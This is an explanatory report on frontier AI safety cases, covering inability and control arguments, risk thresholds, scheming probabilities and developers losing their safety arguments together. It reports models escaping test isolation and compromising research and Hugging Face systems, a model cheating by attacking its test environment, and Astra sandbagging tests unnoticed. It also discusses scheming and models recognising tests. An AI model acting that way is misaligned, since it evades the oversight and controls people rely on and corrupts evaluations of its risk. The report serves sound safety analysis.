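# When No Convincing Safety Argument Exists for Frontier AI: The Options and the Likely Choices

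## What a safety argument is and how one can run out

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before they train or release a new model, they have to judge whether it could break into computer networks on a large scale, act against its operators, or help someone make a biological weapon. A safety argument is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that training or using a given model carries acceptably low risk.

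For several years the companies relied mostly on the safety argument that their models could not do serious harm, so it hardly mattered who used them or for what. In 2025 and 2026 that argument began to fail for the strongest models, notably in biology and cybersecurity. People who agree on most of the facts still disagree about what a developer or a government should do when that argument fails and nobody has a convincing replacement.

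### What a safety case contains

A safety argument can be as short as one paragraph in an announcement, while a safety case sets out the argument in full, for a stated system and use, in a structure that other people can check. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a UK defence standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Safety cases come from the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave a company little reason to examine its system as a whole.

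Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each one for an imaginary model:

- Scope: the model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI system flags suspicious activity to staff. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software, plus some further training. Beyond that the developer must write a new one.
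- Objective: the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million.
- Argument: the model crosses none of a list of capability "red lines", and a model that stays below those lines cannot cause such an event.
- Evidence: test results, the expert consultation that set the red lines, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of how far the model could improve after release.

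The developer has the burden of proof, because reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Most large developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on how to test models and when to add safeguards. Buhl and colleagues say the developer must explain why following this policy keeps the risk acceptable, because compliance alone does not prove the system safe.

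None of this guarantees that a safety case is good. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) wants to rethink the existing safety case sketches for AI using methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

### Four types of argument, and why the first was easy

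*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types and illustrates them with reasons someone might believe that a robber will not steal a diamond.

Four ways to argue that a diamond is safe from a robber have counterparts in AI safety. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The AI counterpart is a model that could not guide a novice through making a pathogen even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the robber is fit and skilled but in jail. Similarly, a model could carry out a cyberattack, but it runs in a sealed environment where a monitor checks what it does. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but is too firmly committed to the law to do so. The equivalent model could sabotage its developer's code, but it has behaved as intended across tests broad enough to show that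 it will continue to do so. In a deference argument, the diamond's owner hires a security service and trusts the manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the AI version, the manager is an AI adviser whose judgement has proved at least as reliable as that of human experts.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four in roughly this order as models grew stronger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a three-level version of the scheme (inability, control and alignment).

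A careful inability argument, which claims that a model can't cause a particular harm, starts with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. The team lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. Testing the harm directly, for example by having the model build a weapon, would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks that a model capable of the real thing should be able to do. A model may fail these tasks at first only because it was prompted badly or is hiding what it can do, so the developer then trains it on human demonstrations of them. If the model still fails, the developer has to defend three claims: that the extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will not acquire the ability later through updates or better surrounding software, and that the red team is not much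 worse than real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

Each of those claims can be wrong, but a developer could tolerate some error while models were weak, because a model that fails even the easy versions of a task is probably a long way from doing the hard one. The argument also did not depend on safeguards holding, on users being honest or on the model having good intentions. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests "strong" for practicality and for the confidence they can give, but "weak" for scalability, the extent to which an argument still applies to very powerful systems.

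The mark is low because dangerous skills overlap with useful ones. Clymer and colleagues consider a system that could automate half of the cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy. Such a system could probably also earn money online and copy itself from server to server, which is one of the abilities the tests cover. A developer that succeeds in building the product it wants will therefore no longer be able to use the inability argument.

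Models soon scored too well for the tests to support inability arguments. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, reports that models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, within a year of its release. On Lab-Bench, a biology test published in July 2024, an OpenAI model scored 75% by September at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, predicted in the article that inability arguments would fail "over the next year". He was about right for biology. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and by February 2026 it had publicly given up the claim that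 its models' capabilities alone could support a strong case for low biological risk.

### The gap

The gap is a period in which the inability argument has failed and no other safety argument convinces informed outsiders. Informed outsiders know the field, have seen the evidence and do not work for the developer, so the developer's own confidence does not close the gap. A model with dangerous abilities is not in the gap if its developer has a control argument that convinces these outsiders.

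A developer in the gap may not have built anything dangerous. A low score on a biology test is decent evidence that a model cannot run a weapons project, but a high score is poor evidence that it can, since plenty of people who would pass the test could not run one either. Anthropic (2026) described this position when it revised its safety policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk and works at Anthropic, uses the term "grey zone" for a state in which no one can show whether the risk is low or high.

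Buhl and colleagues expect that some safety cases will not be fully public. A developer can have good reasons to withhold parts of one. For example, a document that explains why a model cannot help with a certain pathogen may be useful to someone who wants the pathogen. If qualified reviewers from outside the company have read the full case and accept it, there is no gap, even though the public cannot see why. If nobody outside has read it, the gap remains, and the developer can fairly ask only that critics not assume the worst.

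The inability argument can also fail in one risk area and hold in others, because biology, cyberattack and sabotage by the model call for different skills and different tests. (Sabotage is the area where researchers worry about scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.) In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's highest danger threshold for cybersecurity. Although that finding doesn't settle whether the argument holds for biology, it defeats any overall claim of safety based on inability alone, which would need the argument to hold in every area. A developer may still be able to defend a narrower claim about a version of the model that excludes the affected area.

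### How much risk, and how sure

Whether a safety argument should convince depends on two numbers that people often confuse. The acceptable-risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody should train or use the model. The standard of proof is how confident one must be that the risk is below that threshold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard of proof to a forecaster's track record. If a forecaster predicts sunshine and is wrong one time in twenty, one can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from the weather it predicts.

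Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, but the developer's evidence supports only 70% confidence. The regulator could still approve the model in two ways. It could raise the risk threshold, openly accepting a larger danger. For instance, the same evidence might give 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. Or it could keep the 1% threshold and accept 70% confidence. The stated limit would then be unchanged, but there would be a 30% chance that the model exceeds it, by an unknown amount. If the risk in those cases is 2%, the overall chance of catastrophe is at most 1.3%, but if it is 20%, the overall chance could be as high as 6.7%.

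For a single decision with agreed probabilities, only the overall chance matters, so the two numbers can be combined into one. In practice, people dispute the probabilities, and the two shortfalls have different remedies. More testing can raise confidence without any change to the model, whereas a risk that really is too high calls for better safeguards or less exposure.

High confidence is also harder to reach than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues studied a small fragment of a cyber misuse safety case, with seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. If confidence in each of seven independent components is 95%, confidence in the whole is only about 70%. So a developer can be fairly sure of every step and still end up with the shortfall in the example. Barrett and colleagues caution that this holds only where the components are independent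 and must all be true, and that several separate lines of evidence for one claim might give higher confidence. Still, their fragment came from an inability argument, the type that developers understand best.

There is also no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance, over the deployment period, of a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a chance of one in ten million per year for 1,000 deaths or more. Both figures are only illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

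### Training, internal use and public release

A safety argument applies to a particular stage of a model's development or use. During training, the model should be able to access only what is in its test environment. In internal use, the developer's staff work with it, often on the company's own software and research. After public release, anyone with an account can try to misuse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns different protections to each stage: sealed environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse at scale for release.

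An argument can therefore fail at one stage and hold at another. The developer of a model with expert hacking skills may have no convincing argument for giving it to millions of strangers, but a good one for letting fifty vetted engineers use it under supervision. The reverse can also happen if filters make the public version safe enough but staff inside the company run a less restricted version with access to valuable systems.

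Company policies have treated development and deployment unevenly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" capability level must have adequate safeguards before it is deployed. Only a model that reaches the "Critical" level must also have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models, and to internal deployment only in some cases. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

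A developer can lack a convincing safety argument well before it has a product to release, as events at OpenAI in 2026 showed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests on models whose safeguards had been reduced so that testers could see the full extent of their abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of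 reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Full safety cases remained, in its words, an "aspirational north star".

### Five responses

Developers, governments and campaigners have proposed five broad responses to the gap. These can be combined, and OpenAI, for example, backs two of them.

- Stop until someone can show that going ahead is safe. Campaign groups such as PauseAI favour this, as do the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence.
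- Slow every developer by a common rule. OpenAI came out for this in October 2026, through joint action by the laboratories together with government measures.
- Continue, because rivals would continue anyway. This view appeals to developers who think a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it, and Anthropic's 2026 policy change moved some way towards it.
- Approve provisionally, for a limited time and on incomplete evidence, with a duty to supply the rest. It attracts people who look to licensing in other industries. Clymer and colleagues already wanted fixed deployment periods and approvals that a regulator could revoke, though for models that had a safety case to begin with.
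- Restrict access to vetted users or vetted purposes. OpenAI supports a version of this for cybersecurity, where it wants defenders to have advanced models before the same offensive abilities become widely available.

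## Why a convincing replacement may come late

A developer that loses its inability argument can start writing a replacement immediately. How long it takes to convince informed outsiders depends on how capable the model is and how sure they want to be. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was pessimistic about AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely. If such AI arrived within four years, he thought companies had less than a 20% chance of producing a convincing safety case for it. He also thought it unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause just because it lacked one.

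### A strict target

Greenblatt asks for a total existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He chose this figure by weighing the danger against the harm of delay, since about 0.7% of people die each year and advanced AI might save some of them. He guesses that at 0.25%, a developer under no outside pressure could reasonably go ahead without waiting to make its system safer. He has some sympathy for a 1% limit. The limit covers all of the company's models together, including the weaker ones it uses for safety research.

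The safety case has to cover theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company's filters and monitoring protect only the copies it controls, so a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Greenblatt thinks the target very likely requires the top security level in a RAND report on protecting model weights, which means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts that any company will manage this within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity.

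Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic reached a similar view. In February 2026 he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that, within two years, it would reach capabilities that its old policy implied would need protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

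### The arithmetic of scheming

The safety case also has to address scheming, which is hard to rule out by testing because a scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Greenblatt considers scheming reasonably likely before he looks at any evidence. In an optimistic scenario, to which he gives about a 15% chance, the model's architecture, its behaviour, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave all point towards safety. He would then lower his probability of scheming to about 3%.

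A 3% chance that a model is scheming is still twelve times the 0.25% target. If every scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, safeguards would have to stop eleven out of twelve of them to meet the target. A developer could instead look for evidence that its model isn't scheming. To lower the odds of scheming from 3:97 (3%) to 1:399 (0.25%), that evidence would have to be about 12.3 times as likely to appear if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Greenblatt puts this ratio at 13 to one.

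The answer depends heavily on where one starts and what one will accept:

| Probability of scheming after the first round of evidence | Further evidence needed to reach 0.25% | Further evidence needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 44 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 20% | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

Even these figures are generous, because the whole risk allowance goes to scheming, leaving none for theft or for insiders who use the AI to seize power.

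A control argument is the most promising source of the remaining risk reduction. Greenblatt gives about a 60% chance that control measures could cut the risk tenfold without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive, and about 75% for a fourfold cut. A tenfold cut from 3% leaves 0.3%, just above his target of 0.25%. A fourfold cut would be enough for a target of 1%. So much of his pessimism about scheming comes from his choice of target. His pessimism about theft depends less on that choice, because he thinks even a 5% target would probably require the same top level of security.

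Many researchers hope that earlier AI systems will do much of the safety work. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate assumes one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. He halves the benefit to account for delays and other friction, which leaves about six extra years' worth of work. Five of those years come from the faster AI, and the company would first have to show that this AI was not sabotaging the research it was given.

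All of these probabilities are one researcher's judgements, but Greenblatt believes that other well-regarded safety researchers hold roughly similar views, and that even someone two to four times as optimistic could not confidently rule out scheming. Some people at the companies are worried too, including the one in the September 2026 CBS News report *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That estimate is about AI as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with one company's allowance of 0.25%, but someone who holds it will want a lot of evidence before accepting a safety case.

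Nearly two of Greenblatt's four years have now passed. When he wrote, no company had clearly committed to making safety cases of this kind, or said how anyone would enforce such a commitment. Companies have since documented much more. Anthropic publishes long risk assessments and has outsiders review parts of them, and OpenAI has written rules for what a training team must document. Companies have made less progress on the harder problems, if Karnofsky is right about security.

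### The grey zone in practice

Greenblatt was writing about future systems, but Karnofsky's grey zone describes models that people already use. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the idea behind the companies' safety policies. They expected tests to show when a model became dangerous. The developer would then add protections or, if it went without them because its rivals had, tell governments plainly that there was an immediate risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

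Anthropic's experience with biological risk changed Karnofsky's mind. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, which its *Risk Report: February 2026* says include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, vetting of customers who want exemptions, and controls against theft of the weights. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, that it was high. Ambiguous results, like those of the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, can't restore the inability argument, and they give governments little reason to act. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, which is one of his reasons for opposing promises to stop alone.

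In the grey zone, the safety argument relies on safeguards, which can fail for mundane reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for some contractor work. The lapse lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). In February Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", an assessment it has now retroactively downgraded. Contractors may be less of a worry than anonymous members of the public, but Anthropic had based its February assessment in part on a protection that it had not noticed was partly missing.

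### What safety engineers find missing

Some of the difficulty may lie in how AI researchers write safety cases. Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argued in March 2026 that the field has borrowed the safety case from older industries without much of its method. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing what happens when a bird hits an engine is one step among many. The published sketches of AI safety cases mostly start after the model is built, and they argue that it is safe to release because testers have found nothing dangerous in it.

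The York group would start before training. Developers would decide which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, and whether to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. They would log each hazard and what they did about it, and a named person would take responsibility for the remaining risk. The group also finds gaps in the logic of existing work. One published sketch goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

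If this criticism is right, a developer whose inability argument fails on a finished model can't fix the problem with more testing. It can't go back and design that model more carefully, so its first convincing safety case may have to be for the next one. But Feakins and colleagues are mostly criticising research papers, and they concede that many of the quantitative methods used in engineering may not work for AI. They also note that AI has no settled list of hazards and few industry standards from which to derive safety requirements. Better engineering practice would improve the reasoning in safety cases, but it might not make people as confident in an AI system as they expect to be in an aircraft.

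OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜淑情 [Bu Shuqing], 2026), partly meet the criticism because they apply before and during reinforcement learning. The training team must explain how it will contain and monitor the model and keep it from learning bad behaviour. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team must reply. The senior leaders who review the result include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

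These are serious checks, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the process could satisfy the company without convincing anyone else. Full safety cases remain an aspiration for OpenAI. It doubts that they can easily match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

### The case that present risk is low

Developers can answer much of this by pointing out that Greenblatt's standard is for AI that beats the best experts at almost everything, and that the models they have to assess today fall short of that. A more modest argument may be enough for a model that is unreliable on complex tasks, does most of its difficult reasoning in text that people can read, and works under monitoring.

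*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the same rating to the risk of sabotage by its models. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and, with substantial uncertainty, rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low".

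The argument on sabotage combines several kinds of evidence. Earlier models gave little reason to expect hidden dangerous goals, and tests of the current one found none. Anthropic judged the model too weak at deception to have faked those results and limited in how much it could work out without showing its reasoning. Monitoring and security should catch some of the problems that remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* sets out a newer version of the argument in eight numbered claims, one of which is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments combine to support that claim, though none of them alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely".

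Combining evidence in this way is legitimate and can support a low estimate of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, that a model with such goals has a 20% chance of passing the tests, and that one that passes has a 20% chance of getting past the monitoring. The chance of all three is 0.2%, which is below even Greenblatt's target. But if the same skill lets the model fool both the tests and the monitoring, the last figure could be close to 100%, which would raise the total to about 1%.

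Anthropic's August list of limitations acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Either could undermine several parts of the safety argument at once. The evidence about monitoring is also weaker than it may look. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

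Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been mixed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating for automated research. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Most of the tests had stopped being useful before Anthropic had a convincing replacement, though this does not show that the risk was high.

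Anthropic also uses a different standard from Greenblatt's. It concluded in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", which allows some risk in return for the good the company expects to do. Its summary ratings don't include numbers, so a reader can't tell whether a "low" risk would meet a target of 0.25% or 1%. The developers may well be right that present models are much less dangerous than the systems Greenblatt had in mind, but outsiders have less reason to be confident that the arguments prove it.

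### How to tell that the gap has closed

The clearest sign of a convincing replacement would be a published verdict from qualified outsiders that the evidence supports a stated level of risk for a named model and use. The reviewers would need to see all the evidence, and the developer should not be able to suppress an unfavourable verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under weaker conditions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing, and METR expected different terms in future.

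The reviewers should also start from different assumptions, because a case that both optimists and pessimists accept is much stronger than one that only optimists accept. Evidence that counts against scheming by 12 to one would satisfy someone who began with a 3% probability of scheming, but it would leave someone who began at 20% with a probability of about 2%.

Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could plant hidden goals in some models and ask auditors to identify those models without being told which they are. If the auditors caught 95% of the altered models and cleared nearly all the others, a model without a hidden goal would be about 20 times as likely to pass the audit as a model with one. That is stronger evidence than Greenblatt's 3% case requires. But the result would apply to real schemers only if models that develop hidden goals on their own are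 as easy to catch as models with planted goals. Greenblatt doubts that researchers can build test models similar enough to real schemers to show this.

The people who approve a model should be able to defend the decision themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that documents written in a hurry, or partly by AI, can look coherent when nobody properly understands the system. It proposes testing whether decision-makers can explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they do not understand.

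All of this has to happen while the model still matters. METR (2026) published its criticism of the February rating on 8 May, a month after Anthropic issued a risk update for a newer model.

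## Why several developers can lose their arguments at once

The leading developers build similar models and test them in similar ways, so whatever defeats one company's safety argument tends to weaken the others' as well. If only one developer lacked a convincing argument, customers could switch to a rival that had one, and a regulator could point to that rival as proof that the standard is achievable.

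### Who crossed which line, and when

Each large developer sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. When a company announces that a model has reached one, or that it can't rule this out, it gives up the inability argument for that model in that area.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI could still use the inability argument, because its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that neither model reached "High" in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Within a few months, three developers had changed their position on biology. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May with Claude Opus 4, which did so much better than its predecessor on key tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* allowed the company to remove them if later tests showed that the model was below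 the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025. On 1 August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that a model had reached Google's alert threshold for biology, an early-warning level set below the capability threshold.

The table also includes the same companies' announcements about cyberattack, mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and Google assess biology together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

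| Date | Developer and model | Area | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology | Might have reached the threshold |
| June 2025 | OpenAI, upcoming models | Biology | Approaching "High" |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology | Might have reached the threshold; by November, Google had concluded that it had not |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, capability threshold not |
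| February 2026 | OpenAI, a newly released model | Cyberattack | The first model it treated as "High" |
| February 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, capability threshold not |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattack | Safeguards strong enough for general release did not yet exist |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyberattack | Might have reached "Critical" |
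| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyberattack | Reached "Critical" |

Anthropic's cyber entry looks different because the company tracked cyberattack capability without a formal threshold, at least in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers' tests, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Google also became more cautious after its last entry. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public at the end of September 2026.

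The companies set their thresholds at different levels, and they change them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) put that model below even the alert threshold for biology, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench. Google had rewritten the threshold to focus on expected harm in the real world. Expert testers had also found that the model mostly saved time and gave too little detail for an attacker to act on. Google could therefore make its inability argument again, partly because of this new evidence and partly because it had changed the threshold.

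### The Astra assessment

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI's earlier models had reached "High" at most.

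OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers hadn't known about. In tests led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

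On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model with limits on its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported these limits in advance. OpenAI went from doubting its inability argument to releasing the model on a different safety argument in 27 days.

The new argument is that safeguards will stop both malicious users and the model itself. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, although OpenAI has further filters in addition to the model's own refusals. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the trials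 that simulated the original test environment, and Astra never did.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such abilities generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. OpenAI may have built them by September. But OpenAI reported these figures itself, so they can't establish whether its safeguards were robust enough when it released Astra.

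### What the developers have in common

Rival models reach similar performance within months of each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area it tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. At that pace, a developer six months behind the leader has about 60% of the leader's performance. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

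The developers also share tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used GPQA to assess biological ability, as Transformer reported, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used LAB-Bench. Once models reach the top of a shared test, every developer that relied on low scores loses the same evidence.

Developers are likely to share more of their testing methods and evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) described an emerging consensus among the industry body's member companies on cyber thresholds and how to test for them. The Forum also coordinated and helped pay for a laboratory trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with biological work, and Google used the preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Common methods make results easier to compare, and a company may not want to pay for such a trial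 alone. But a flaw in the trial's design would mislead everyone who relies on it.

A small group of outside evaluators checks the results of several developers. If one evaluator underestimates what a model can do when prompted well, every developer it checks gets the same false reassurance, and when the mistake is discovered, outsiders will doubt all of those results. The danger is smaller when evaluators choose their own methods. Google's outside testers did so for Gemini 3 Pro, and their findings agreed with Google's.

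Models that recognise tests may undermine the most safety arguments at once, because one company's discovery casts doubt on everyone's results. Google tests situational awareness, which is how well a model understands its circumstances, including how closely people oversee it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in November 2025. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, though its results on the others were too erratic to reach the alert threshold. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors noticing. By October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a separate section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological and similar risks.

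Astra hid its abilities when testers pushed it to, although OpenAI found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Once outsiders know that one leading model can hide its abilities, they have less reason to trust a low score from any comparable model. A high score is still believable as long as the model hasn't seen the answers. The doubt therefore mainly affects developers that still base their safety arguments on what their models can't do.

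Some arguments also depend on the same external barriers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) rated the risk of malicious use as generally low because governments have strong controls against weapons proliferation. Google made a similar point about Deep Think, noting that an attacker would still need restricted tools and materials. If those controls turned out to be weak, both companies' arguments would be less convincing.

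### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose three developers each have a 30% chance (an invented figure) of lacking a convincing safety argument at a given time. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three lack one is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as the discovery that models have been faking a common test, defeats all three arguments 20% of the time. To keep each developer's total at 30%, its argument has to fail for its own reasons in 12.5% of the remaining cases, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. All three developers then lack an argument 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2% of the time, more than seven times as often as if their failures were independent.

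| | Independent failures | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three have an argument | 34% | 54% |
| One or two lack one | 63% | 26% |
| All three lack one | 3% | 20% |

The shared cause makes it more likely that all three developers have a good argument at the same time, and also more likely that none do. A long stretch in which all three have one is therefore weak evidence that they won't all fail together. If one developer has lost its argument, the chance that both rivals have too is 9% if the losses are independent and 67% with the shared cause.

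A real shared cause would probably not defeat every argument. If it defeated each one only 80% of the time, and each developer's overall chance of lacking an argument stayed at 30%, all three would lack one about 11% of the time, which is still four times the figure for independent failures.

### No safe substitute, and nobody to shame

Customers and regulators are worse off when developers all lose their safety arguments at once than when only one does. A hospital or bank that has built its software around a frontier model then can't switch to an equally capable one with a better safety argument, though it can go back to an older model for some of the work. A regulator can bar one company's model with little disruption to the public if rivals meet the standard, but if they all miss it, enforcing the standard takes every frontier model off the market. The regulator will also find it hard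 to answer the claim that nobody could meet the standard, because it can't point to a company that does.

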